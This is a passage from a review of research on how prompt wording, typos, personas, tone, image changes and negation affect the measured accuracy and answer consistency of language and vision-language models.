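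Rigid scoring affected older models too. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, using the judge cut the standard deviation from 14.1 to 1.8 points and raised average accuracy from 37% to 56%. Some of the swings that Sclar and colleagues found probably had the same cause, but it is hard to say how many, because their LLaMA-2 models weren't chat models and their prompts included worked examples that showed the answer format.

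Careful scoring rules can work as well as a judge. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the usual scoring software recognises equivalent expressions, and its results were about as stable as the judge's.

A judge can also introduce variation. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged its own answers on ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation was 2.0 points, compared with 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) therefore tests changes to the model's prompt separately from changes to the judge's prompt, since changing the judge's prompt tests the measuring instrument rather than the model.

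Better scoring can't correct every measurement error. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) describes a maths test whose prompt told models to put their answer in a box, using the word "ANSWER" as a placeholder. Some replies contained a box with the word "ANSWER" and no solution. The models did fail to answer, but this is weak evidence about their mathematical ability, and the remedy is a clearer prompt.

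In other cases the new wording changes the question. Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, had language models reword each of 11,469 questions nine times. In one of their examples of sensitivity, the model correctly answered Khartoum when asked "At which city do the Blue and White Niles meet?" The new version asked for a "geographical location", and the model answered "Sudan's confluence". That answer is vague, but the new question no longer asks for a city.

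### Typos and stray characters

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested a wider range of changes on eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. They sorted the changes into four groups:

- **Word-level changes** include typos, missing small words, extra spaces, and split or merged words.
- **Padding** puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
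- **Added text** includes a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase.
- **Paraphrases** reword the question.

The table shows how many percentage points each model lost, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Each figure is for the most harmful change in its group.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
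| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The results in the paraphrase column largely agree with those of Hua and colleagues. Seven of the eight models lost no more than 1.2 points from rewording, and both Llama 3.1 models improved with every paraphrase. GPT-5 lost more on average, but the size of its loss is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 12.4 points.

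Word-level changes hurt every model's performance, but the changes were severe. At the default setting, each word had a 50% chance of getting a typo, far more than in most people's messages. Taking the worst change in each group also makes the word-level losses look larger, because that group contains six changes and the others contain three. Averaged over all six, the loss was 3.2 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.5 for GPT-5.

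Romanou and colleagues checked that the altered questions were still answerable. GPT-5, with more reasoning, judged that only five of 2,400 had lost crucial information, and human reviewers agreed with its judgments 94% of the time. The questions may still have been harder to read, so the losses from typos don't necessarily come from an arbitrary quirk like the one with the colons.

The largest loss, 21.6 points, is for Llama 3.1-8B with quotation marks around the prompt, and rigid scoring probably explains part of it. Brittlebench counts an answer only if the model puts it inside a particular tag. When the prompt also included worked examples, the same quotation marks lowered the model's accuracy from 33.1% to 10.7%. That is below the 20–25% that guessing would give on most of these tests, so many replies probably contained no answer the software could read.

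A separate analysis of Claude Opus 4.5 excluded unreadable replies. In that analysis, typos, missing small words and extra spaces lowered scores by 2.8 points on average, compared with 5.1 in the main results. The two figures aren't fully comparable because the separate analysis gives larger benchmarks more weight, but scores still fell when every reply contained a readable answer. Asking Claude to reason step by step reduced the drop only slightly, to 2.4 points.

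Some of the damage from wording changes is real rather than measurement error. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, word-level changes to the prompt lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model copied split words from the prompt into its code, producing names like "numbe r", so the programs wouldn't run.

**Changes in ranking.** A single change to the prompt altered the order of the six open models in 63% of cases, including those where only two neighbours swapped places. When the prompt had no worked examples, the average correlation between the old and new rankings was between 0.80 and 0.91 for most changes. For comparison, swapping one pair of neighbours among six models gives a correlation of 0.94, and swapping three separate pairs gives 0.83. Quotation marks and line breaks altered the order more, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.63.

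Variation also remains when a judge scores open-ended answers. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, gave Qwen-Plus 12,000 instructions in 11 wordings each, and Grok 4 Fast rated the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average ratings varied less between wordings, which the paper calls a scaling law. The rating scale could produce much of this pattern, since an instruction that averages 95 out of 100 has little room to vary. Some rewordings also made the task less clear by adding ambiguity or unrelated background.

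### Steady averages, changing answers

A model's average can stay the same while its individual answers change. To check their judge, Hua and colleagues had three students mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Whether the answer was right depended on the template for 27% of the questions but not for the other 73%. On ARC-Challenge, where Gemma-2's average accuracy hardly changed, the answers to 14% of the questions switched between right and wrong at least once.

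Romanou and colleagues measure this by splitting the variance of the results. Let $Y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $D$ the question and $P$ the version of the prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y\mid D]\big)}_{\text{questions}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y\mid D)\big]}_{\text{prompts}}$$

The questions term is large when some questions are consistently easy and others consistently hard. The prompts term is large when the same question comes out right with one wording and wrong with another. Suppose a model answers four questions with two prompts:

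| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| Prompt B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 75% |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% |
| Variance between prompts | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | |

1. The total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875.
2. Each question's average lies 0.25 from the overall average of 0.75, so the questions term is 0.25² = 0.0625.
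3. The prompts term is the mean of the last row, 0.125.

The prompt therefore accounts for two thirds of the variance (0.125 / 0.1875), although both prompts give 75% accuracy. If prompt B had produced the same four results as prompt A, the prompt's share would be zero and the accuracy would still be 75%.

In Brittlebench, the prompt's share was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Hua and colleagues don't report this share, but it follows from their agreement statistic, Fleiss' kappa ($\kappa$). With $n$ prompts and right-or-wrong scores, the two are related by

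$$\text{prompt's share}=(1-\kappa)\,\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Their kappas for the six benchmarks run from 0.67 to 0.79, which gives shares of 19% to 30%, so a noticeable part of the variation came from the template even with human marking and no typos. Hua and colleagues are right that average scores are steadier than earlier work suggested, but the answer a user gets to a single question can still depend on the wording.

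Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so their figures also include any randomness in the models' answers and are upper limits on the prompt's effect. They also used GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its results may not hold for normal use. The share also depends on which changes they tested, since harsher ones would raise it.

The prompt's share of the variance can also be high because a model is guessing. A model that guesses afresh each time gets different questions right under each prompt, so nearly all of its variance is attributed to the prompt. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the prompt's share was high on GPQA because many models are now similarly good at it, but for the smaller models, guessing seems at least as likely an explanation.

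### Personas, threats and tips

Popular prompting advice includes telling a model that it is an expert, threatening it or offering it money. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested expert personas on six models. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a short one and 66.3% with a long one. Personas helped more with style and behaviour. A "safety monitor" persona raised the refusal rate for harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9% on one test. Personas also improved ratings for writing and extracting information, but lowered them for coding.

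In Brittlebench, a persona lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 1.0 point and GPT-5's by 4.0 points. A persona can help set the tone of an answer, but these results give little reason to expect it to add knowledge.

Studies of politeness show how easily a small test can mislead. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) reported that GPT-4o scored 84.8% with very rude prompts and 80.8% with very polite ones, but the test had 50 questions, so the gap amounted to two questions. When Dobariya and Kumar (2026) repeated the test for a longer paper of the same name, the gap was 0.4 points.

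They also tested four models on 570 MMLU questions, running each tone ten times. The flattering prompts described the model as never wrong, and the threatening ones included lines like "I will destroy you".

| Model | Neutral | Very polite | Very rude | Flattering | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 81.0% | 81.2% | 80.8% | 79.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 89.8% | 90.7% |
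| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9% | 72.6% | 67.0% | 60.5% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4% | 80.3% | 78.0% | 78.1% | 71.2% |

Threats helped only Gemini 2.5 Flash, by about seven questions out of 570. Dobariya and Kumar call this gain statistically significant, but their test treats the ten runs as the sample. It therefore shows that the gain would probably recur on these 570 questions, not that it would appear on others. The 11-point loss for GPT-5-nano is harder to dismiss. They suspect that threats set off the model's safety training. Their software looks for an answer letter, so it would count a refusal as a mistake, and refusals may explain part of the loss.

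Other studies of tone found mostly small or inconsistent effects. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) found that very rude prompts usually lowered accuracy a little, but few of the differences were significant, and none of Gemini's were. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and Chhikara, 2026) found that the effect of politeness depended on the language and the model. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) reports ten runs of GPT-4o for each tone. The model's average accuracy differed by only 0.2 points between flattering, polite and very polite prompts, while individual runs with very polite prompts differed by up to 2.1 points.

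*The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested offers of a tip, an idea taken from a social media post. The offers ranged from $1 to $1,000, but the models tested, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are too old to be good evidence about current models. The closest recent evidence comes from Brittlebench, which tested emotional appeals. When the prompt contained no worked examples, these appeals improved none of the eight models' scores and lowered GPT-5's by about four points.

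### Testing with many prompts

Predicting which wordings will fail would take less work than testing them all, but Razavi and colleagues found this difficult. They asked a small Llama 3.1 model whether it could answer each version of a question. On trivia questions, its predictions were right less than half the time, mainly because it nearly always predicted success. A classifier trained to make these predictions reached about 66%.

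Sclar and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the range of scores across several plausible formats. This matters most when comparing models, because a single format might favour one of them. Someone building a product around one fixed prompt can reasonably test only that prompt.

A dozen templates may be enough to estimate a model's average score. On ARC-Challenge, Hua and colleagues got similar standard deviations and rankings from 12 templates and from more than 100. Finding a model's worst score takes more templates, because the lowest score can keep falling as testers add prompts.

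The tester should also run some prompts several times, because a difference between two wordings means little if repeated runs of one wording differ as much. Counting unreadable replies separately from wrong answers shows how much of a drop in score comes from the format. Reporting how often individual answers change also helps, since an average can hide these changes. Promptception and PARC test vision-language models with many prompts, and in these models the image is another possible source of variation.

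## How much does wording matter when the model also sees an image?

A user can ask a model the same question about a photograph in different words, and the photograph can show the same scene brighter, blurred or turned on its side. Most research on these variations uses multiple-choice questions, where a changed answer is easy to detect.

### Sixty-one prompts for the same questions

Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025), in *Promptception*, tested eight open models and two proprietary ones, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They kept the questions, options and pictures the same and changed the instruction or the layout in 61 ways. Their three benchmarks were MMStar (1,500 questions chosen because they need the image), MMMU-Pro and MVBench, which uses videos. The plainest prompt was "Answer with the option letter from the given choices directly." These are some of the accuracies on MMStar:

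| Prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | InternVL2.5-38B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 53.5% | 51.5% | 68.5% | 56.0% |
| Plain instruction, misspelled | 52.1% | 51.5% | 68.1% | 56.0% |
| "Focus strictly on the image" | 49.2% | 52.9% | 68.0% | 55.3% |
| "Think step by step" | 63.2% | 61.6% | 68.0% | 56.1% |
| Put the letter on the last line | 62.3% | 63.1% | 67.1% | 55.5% |
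| Act as a careless student | 28.3% | 20.1% | 64.9% | 55.5% |

Ismithdeen and colleagues report deviations of up to 15% among prompts that differ only in how they ask for the answer. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-4o scored 52.7% when told to respond only with the letter and 66.2% when told to put the letter on the last line. The second wording lets the model write out its reasoning first, so much of this gap probably comes from the reasoning rather than the phrasing.

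The proprietary models' scores varied more than most of the open models' did. Ismithdeen and colleagues attribute this to more thorough instruction tuning, which makes a model respond to small differences in the instruction. Results from the careless-student prompt, which told the model to rush and overlook details, support their explanation. Both proprietary models did far worse with this prompt. Seven of the eight open models lost less than four points, so they mostly ignored the role.

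With this prompt, Gemini's score on four-option MMMU-Pro questions fell to 18.3%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Unless many replies were unreadable, the model must have identified some right answers and selected other options.

A model can therefore look steady because it ignores instructions. Seven of the 61 prompts keep the plain instruction and change only its position, the headings or the style of the option labels, so they are a better test of sensitivity to form. On MMStar, the gap between the best and worst of these seven layouts was 2.4 points for GPT-4o, 3.5 for Gemini and between 1.2 and 3.9 for the open models. By this measure, the proprietary models were not clearly more sensitive than the open ones.

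The smallest model, InternVL2.5-1B, was unstable for a different reason. It sometimes copied the prompt's placeholder word, "LETTER", instead of choosing an option. This lowered its MMStar score by 21.3 points when the prompt told it to act as a politician. Another open model, Molmo, lost 20.5 points when the instruction ended in "(A/A/A/A)", which it repeated as its answer.

### Advice that reversed between the two groups

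Based on their results, Ismithdeen and colleagues give separate advice for proprietary and open models, and recommend step-by-step reasoning only for the proprietary ones. However, the two groups received different versions of these prompts. The open models' version asked for reasoning but ended by telling them to respond only with the answer letter, which left no room to write any reasoning. The proprietary models could reason first and put the letter on the last line.

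The prompt that asks only for the letter on the last line is a fairer comparison, because both groups received the same wording. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy on MMStar by 8.8 points and Gemini's by 11.6, but lowered it for seven of the eight open models. The reversal may therefore be real, although the open models may have answered without reasoning. Adding "think step by step" made little further difference to the proprietary models. GPT-4o gained 0.9 points and Gemini lost 1.5.

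Ismithdeen and colleagues also reverse their advice on telling a model to focus on the image, recommending it for open models and warning against it for proprietary ones. Their detailed results support only the warning. Averaged over the open models, the prompt barely changed accuracy (−0.1 points on MMStar, −0.4 on MMMU-Pro and +0.4 on MVBench). GPT-4o lost 4.3 points on MMStar, and Gemini lost 5.6 on MMMU-Pro but gained 1.4 on MMStar. The prompt told models to base their analysis solely on the image, which is a poor fit for university-level questions that also require outside knowledge.

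The recommendation to threaten proprietary models with penalties has weaker support. GPT-4o scored 59.7% on MMStar when the prompt threatened a penalty, 6.2 points higher than with the plain instruction. But that prompt also introduced a new answer format, "Answer:" followed by the letter, and GPT-4o scored 57.8% with the format alone. On MMMU-Pro, it scored higher with the format alone (61.3%) than with the threat added (59.6%).

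The answer format may matter more than the wording because it changes how the model processes the image. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traced whether a model's answer depended on its internal states for the image or for the text. Four rewordings per task did not change which states the answer mainly depended on, but switching between multiple-choice and open answers did for object recognition.

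For questions about a photograph, these results favour a plain request that lets the model work through the problem before it answers. Describing the answer format in ordinary words is safer than using a placeholder, particularly with a small model. Small models also do better with simple layouts. Putting the whole prompt into JSON, a data format for software, lowered InternVL2.5-1B's score on MMStar by 8.2 points, compared with 2.4 for the 38-billion-weight version. For videos, Ismithdeen and colleagues recommend mentioning that the frames are in chronological order, but doing so changed each open model's accuracy by less than one point.

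### Correcting scores for chance

In *PARC*, Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested 22 open models on seven datasets with 11 kinds of change to the words or the pictures. Six of the datasets show two pictures side by side and ask a question like "Which animal has longer fur?", with "Left" and "Right" as the options.

Some of the changes alter the right answer, which can also alter the chance of guessing it. For example, if a picture shows a red pen and the question is "Which object is red?", with the options pen, notebook and cup, one option is right and a random guess succeeds a third of the time. Changing the question to "Which object is not red?" makes two options right and raises that chance to two thirds.

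Schmalfuss and colleagues therefore measure how far a score $s$ lies above or below the score from guessing, $s_{\text{rand}}$:

$$s_{\text{calib}}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{s-s_{\text{rand}}}{1-s_{\text{rand}}} & \text{if } s\ge s_{\text{rand}}\\[2ex]\dfrac{s-s_{\text{rand}}}{s_{\text{rand}}} & \text{if } s<s_{\text{rand}}\end{cases}$$

The result is 1 for a perfect score, 0 for guessing and −1 if every answer is wrong. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions like the first one right and 70% of those like the second (invented figures). After the correction, the scores are 0.27 / 0.67 = 0.40 and 0.03 / 0.33 = 0.10, so the model is barely better than guessing on the questions with "not", even though its uncorrected score is higher there. The same reversal happened with real models on MMBench, the one dataset with more than two options per question.

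The study also combines accuracy with certainty. For each question, a statistical method called conformal prediction builds a set $C$ of likely answers from the model's probabilities, large enough to include the right answer at least 90% of the time. If $P$ is the set of all the options, certainty and reliability are

$$\text{cert}=1-\frac{|C|-1}{|P|-1},\qquad \text{rel}=(2\,\text{acc}-1)\cdot\text{cert}$$

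With four options, certainty is 1 if only one answer is likely, 0.67 if two are, and 0 if all four are. Reliability is close to 1 when a model is confident and right, and close to −1 when it is confident and wrong.

This formula gives a reliability of zero at 50% accuracy, which matches random guessing only when there are two options. For other tests, Schmalfuss and colleagues replace $\text{acc}$ with $\text{acc}^m$, where $m=\log 2/\log(1/\text{acc}_{\text{rand}})$, so that guessing always gives zero. On MMBench, where guessing achieves 27% accuracy, a model with 60% accuracy and a certainty of 0.8 has a reliability of 0.16 before this correction and 0.42 after it.

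The next table shows corrected results averaged over all 22 models. Consistency measures how often a model kept its answer when the right answer stayed the same, or changed it when the right answer changed.

| Change | Right answer | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.49 | – |
| Question turned into an instruction | Same | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Shorter question | Same | 0.45 | 0.73 |
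| Longer question | Same | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Blurred picture | Same | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Brightened picture | Same | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Picture rotated by 90 degrees | Same | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| "Not" added | Different | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| "More" replaced by "less" | Different | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Opposite word, such as "shorter" for "longer" | Different | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| The two pictures swapped | Different | 0.53 | 0.46 |
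| One picture replaced | Different | 0.33 | 0.00 |

Rewording the question without changing its meaning lowered accuracy only slightly. The longer question lowered the score by 0.07, which is about 3.5 percentage points on a test with two options. Individual answers changed more than accuracy did. On the six two-option datasets, the three rewordings changed between 12% and 20% of answers.

Swapping the two pictures slightly raised average accuracy, but models chose the same side as before about 27% of the time, when they should have switched. This suggests that many answers depended on the pictures' position as well as their content.

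InternVL2-40B was the most reliable model, at 0.40, and larger models did better within each family. Family mattered more than size, since InternVL2-2B was about as reliable as LLaVA-1.5 13B. Schmalfuss and colleagues suspect that carefully selected training data is the reason, but the families also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data. Reliability also partly reflects a model's accuracy, so consistency is the better guide to how much wording matters.

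### When a synonym picks out someone else

Wording can have more visible effects when a system has to select an object. Deka, Sethi and Ali (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Vision-Language Grounding*, used a detector to draw boxes around people in 263 photographs, seven per photograph on average. A small CLIP model then compared each cropped box with a prompt, and the system selected the box with the highest score:

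$$b^*(p)=\arg\max_{b}\,s(b,p)$$

Here $s(b,p)$ is the cosine similarity between box $b$ and prompt $p$. The six prompts were "a person", "a human", "people", "a pedestrian", "a woman" and "a boy with a hat". On average, they selected 2.11 different boxes per photograph.

That average overstates the effect of synonyms, since "a woman" and "a boy with a hat" should select different people. The closest pair to synonyms, "a person" and "a human", selected different boxes in 17% of the photographs. The boxes for "a pedestrian" differed from those for each of these two prompts in about a quarter of the photographs.

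When a system selects only the highest-scoring box, a small change in scores can make it select a different object. Suppose three workers are standing on the building site. For "a person", their boxes might score 0.262, 0.260 and 0.241, so the system selects the first worker. For "a human", they might score 0.258, 0.261 and 0.240. No score has changed by more than 0.004, but the system now selects the second worker, who may be on the other side of the picture. The scores are likely to be close here because all three boxes fit the prompt. If the other boxes contained a truck and a lighthouse, such a small change would rarely matter.

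The system must also choose one box even when several are correct. In a photograph of seven people, "a person" could mean any of them, so a different choice isn't necessarily a mistake. Deka and colleagues didn't measure whether the choices were right. A user who wants a particular worker can describe what sets that worker apart, such as "the worker on the ladder", or mark them on the picture.

In the examples that Deka and colleagues show, averaging the six prompts' scores did not help, and the system sometimes switched from selecting a whole person to selecting part of one. Averaging helps CLIP classify photographs because its templates all describe the same label, but here it mixed prompts that describe different people. The study tested only one combination of detector and matching model, and detectors that use the prompt while searching for objects may behave differently.

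### Comparison with text-only models

Wording seems to affect average accuracy no more with images than without them. Across the ten models in *Promptception*, the median spread in MMStar accuracy between the seven layouts of the plain instruction was 1.9 points. Sclar and colleagues found a median spread of 7.5 points across ten formats for text-only models, but those models were older and the scoring was more rigid. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by no more than about one point for most models in *Brittlebench*, and by roughly 1.5 to 3.5 points on two-option tests in *PARC*.

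Individual answers are also unstable in text-only models. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trained a model to write paraphrases that keep the meaning but cause errors. After one such paraphrase, GPT-5 got wrong 4.5% to 9.9% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. This is lower than the 12% to 20% in *PARC*, but GPT-5 is a much stronger model, and *PARC* also counted changes from wrong to right. A fair comparison would give one model the same questions twice, once with a picture and once with a written description of it. None of these studies did this.

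Rigid scoring, which caused much of the apparent sensitivity in text-only tests, probably explains less here. Ismithdeen and colleagues used software to find the letter in each reply and, when that failed, had GPT-4o mini infer which option the model meant. When they checked replies from two models on MMStar by hand, the extracted letter matched a person's reading 99.7% of the time for InternVL2.5-38B and 99.3% for GPT-4o. So few misreadings can't explain GPT-4o's 25-point drop when prompted to act as a careless student, unless nearly all of them involved that one prompt.

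The manual check didn't cover Gemini or the smaller models. It also doesn't change the scoring of replies such as "LETTER", which the software correctly treats as containing no answer. These count as mistakes, but they don't show whether the model understood the picture. On charts and simple geometric scenes, *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models* (2026) accepted answers even when extra text surrounded them, which raised three open models' accuracy by 0, 1.1 and 3.6 points.

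### Evidence from newer models

No study has fully repeated *Promptception* or *PARC* on 2026 models. The closest is a smaller check by Wang, Xu and Huang (2026) in *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*. They gave GPT-5.5 two tasks, judging from short clips whether a robot had collided with something and whether it was about to, with 120 clips for each task.

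Rewording every sentence of the prompt raised accuracy from 45.0% to 47.5% on existing collisions and lowered it from 49.2% to 47.5% on imminent ones. Asking for only a letter, without the intermediate estimates of distance and movement, lowered accuracy on existing collisions to 39.2%. This fits the pattern in GPT-4o, though with 120 clips the difference is only slightly larger than the margin of error. The software parsed all 960 answers, so extraction failures did not affect accuracy.

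Wang and colleagues also ran the unchanged prompt three times. Pairs of runs gave the same answer for about 89% of the clips on existing collisions and 90% of those on imminent ones. Answers to the reworded prompt matched answers to the original for 86% and 92% of the clips, respectively. Rewording the prompt changed about as many answers as running the same prompt again.

Other models of 2026 differ widely in how much wording changes their answers. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) used two prompts to ask commercial models which way the symbols on eye charts pointed. Claude gave the same answer to both prompts on every chart. Grok did so on 42% of charts in its fast mode and on all charts in its thinking mode. Gemini's agreement fell from 75% to 50% with more thinking. These percentages are consistent with a set of 12 charts, in which case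 Gemini's fall amounts to three charts. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) also found no consistent benefit from reasoning when vision-language models rated robots' progress on reworded tasks, although reasoning helped GPT-5.1.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Latent Knowledge Stability in Multimodal Large Language Models*, examined the internals of 15 open models, including Qwen3.5 and InternVL3.5. They estimated how much a change in the input weakened a model's preference for its initial answer. For 14 of the models, rewording the question weakened that preference less than reordering the answer options did.

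Rewording a question can change a medical model's answers even when its average accuracy stays steady, so average accuracy alone isn't enough to judge reliability. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), rewording questions about tissue samples had no detectable effect on accuracy but changed 8% to 23% of answers. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that rewording changed 3% to 38% of answers about breast density, and many of these changes were from one wrong answer to another.

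In *PSF-Med* (2026), rewording questions about chest X-rays changed between 3.3% and 36.8% of answers, depending on the model. The models that the researchers ran themselves always output the most likely next token, so random variation can't explain why those models' answers changed. Replacing a word with a synonym changed the fewest answers, while switching between asking whether a finding was present and asking whether it was absent changed the most.

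## Do models act on a prompt that says "not"?

A model that overlooks the word "no" in a prompt can do the opposite of what the user asked. Asked for "a building site with no cranes", for example, it might return a photograph with cranes. In tests by Schmalfuss and colleagues, adding "not" to a question lowered accuracy more than any rewording that kept the meaning.

### Matching models choose by the nouns

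Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, introduced NegBench, about 79,000 tests with photographs, videos and chest X-rays. In one part, a matching model has to pick the right description of a picture from four. For a photograph with a crane but no truck, the options might be:

- The picture shows a crane but no truck.
- The picture shows a truck but no crane.
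- The picture shows a truck.
- The picture shows no crane.

A model that only compared the nouns with the picture would choose the last option, since its one object, the crane, is there.

CLIP-type models often made this mistake. Most scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the best result was 39%, for OpenAI's CLIP on everyday photographs. On another set of photographs, CLIP answered 82% of questions correctly when the right option was a positive statement and 3% when it was a negative one. Guessing would do much better, so CLIP must have consistently picked wrong options.

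The overall scores are less certain than this pattern. An appendix to the paper gives 16% instead of 39% for the same model on the same photographs, and 45% for another CLIP model on artificial images. Most questions have both a template version and a paraphrased version, which may explain the difference. Larger encoders and newer matching models such as SigLIP did not clearly improve the scores.

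Negation reduced accuracy less when models searched for a photograph. Alhamoud and colleagues added a true statement about a missing object to each caption, such as "There is no truck in the image." The share of searches in which CLIP ranked the right photograph among its top five fell from 54.8% to 48.0%. CLIP could often still find the photograph because the rest of the caption described it.

Alhamoud and colleagues tested models on chest X-rays with two types of question. One asked which of two conditions the image showed, and the other asked whether the image did or did not show a single condition. Accuracy on the second type, which involves negation, was 15.8% lower for BioMedCLIP and 33.2% lower for CONCH. CONCH was built for tissue samples, so its result is a poor guide to how well a specialised X-ray model would do.

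### Why CLIP overlooks "no"

Captions rarely state what a picture lacks. *Know "No" Better* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found negation words in only 0.7% of the captions in LAION-400M, a public collection of image-text pairs that developers used to train open versions of CLIP. Even in those captions, the negation often had nothing to do with the picture, as in one about changing a car battery "WITHOUT losing settings".

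The training method also does little to teach CLIP from captions that contain negation. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* that a training batch rarely contains both "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass", so the nouns are usually enough to match each image with its caption. They also suggest that a single embedding per text is too limited to represent objects, attributes, positions and negation reliably.

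LLaVA's results support the explanation based on training text. LLaVA uses one of CLIP's image encoders, but its language model learned from ordinary text, where negation is common. LLaVA did much better than CLIP on NegBench's multiple-choice questions.

CLIP's text encoder represents negation to some extent. Sammani and colleagues had a language model negate 4,000 captions, then trained a simple classifier to distinguish the originals from the negated versions using the encoder's internal state. At the fourth layer, the classifier was at least 99% accurate for all three CLIP models they tested. Its weights define a direction in the encoder's internal space that separates negated captions from ordinary ones.

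The result shows that the encoder contains some information about negation, even though this information has little effect on the final match. But the classifier could have reached this accuracy just by detecting words like "no" and "without", so the result doesn't show that CLIP encodes which object the caption negates.

### Image generators draw what the prompt rules out

*NEGT2IBENCH* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested negation in image generation with pairs of prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". Other pairs concerned materials or the relation between two objects, such as whether a backpack is above a parking meter. A picture passes only if every named object appears, so a picture without the cup fails.

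Eleven open models each made four pictures per prompt for 4,800 prompts, 211,200 pictures in total. Software checked the pictures for objects, colours, materials and positions. On a sample of 600, its results matched the majority judgement of three human annotators 87% of the time.

With one statement in the prompt, accuracy on colour was 85.0% when the statement was positive and 31.3% when it was negated. If the models had ignored "non-" completely, at least 85% of the pictures would have shown the forbidden colour, and accuracy would have been no more than 15%. So the models sometimes acted on the negation. But a model that picked one of the ten tested colours at random would avoid the forbidden one about 90% of the time. Naming a colour apparently makes it more likely to appear, even in a prompt that rules it out. A direct test would need a control prompt that names no colour, such as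 "a cup", and Elfatairy and colleagues leave that test for later work.

Accuracy barely changed for proximity, from 45.8% for positive statements to 43.2% for negated ones. This doesn't mean that models handled these negations well, because the software classifies any two objects as either near each other or far apart, so a model that ignored "not" would still pass up to 54.2% of the time. For statements about which object is in front, accuracy rose slightly with negation, from 41.7% to 44.0%, but more than half of the passes on the negated statements came from pictures where the software couldn't determine which object was in front.

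Across all prompts, 41.5% of the failed statements failed because the picture showed exactly what the prompt had forbidden. Half of the statements in the test were negated, so these cases make up about 49% of the negated statements.

These are some of the models' accuracies on prompts with a single statement:

| Model | Positive | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 76.3% | 42.6% |
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | 72.8% | 29.0% |
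| Qwen-Image | 67.5% | 35.2% |
| BLIP3-o NEXT | 67.2% | 48.7% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 55.2% | 54.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 36.1% | 44.1% |

Nine of the eleven models did worse on negated statements. The exceptions were two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old model that often fails to draw the property a prompt asks for, which helps it when the prompt asks for the property to be absent. A small drop therefore doesn't prove that a model handles negation well, though Janus-Pro-7B also had the highest accuracy on negated statements.

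### An index based on pairs of pictures

Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, measured how much a negated prompt changes the picture. Each test has a positive prompt, such as one for a tiger in a jungle clearing, and a negated prompt for the same scene without the tiger. Three vision models estimate how clearly the tiger is present in each picture, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the median becomes the picture's score. The index, called NSI, is the difference

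$$\mathrm{NSI}=R^{+}-R^{-}$$

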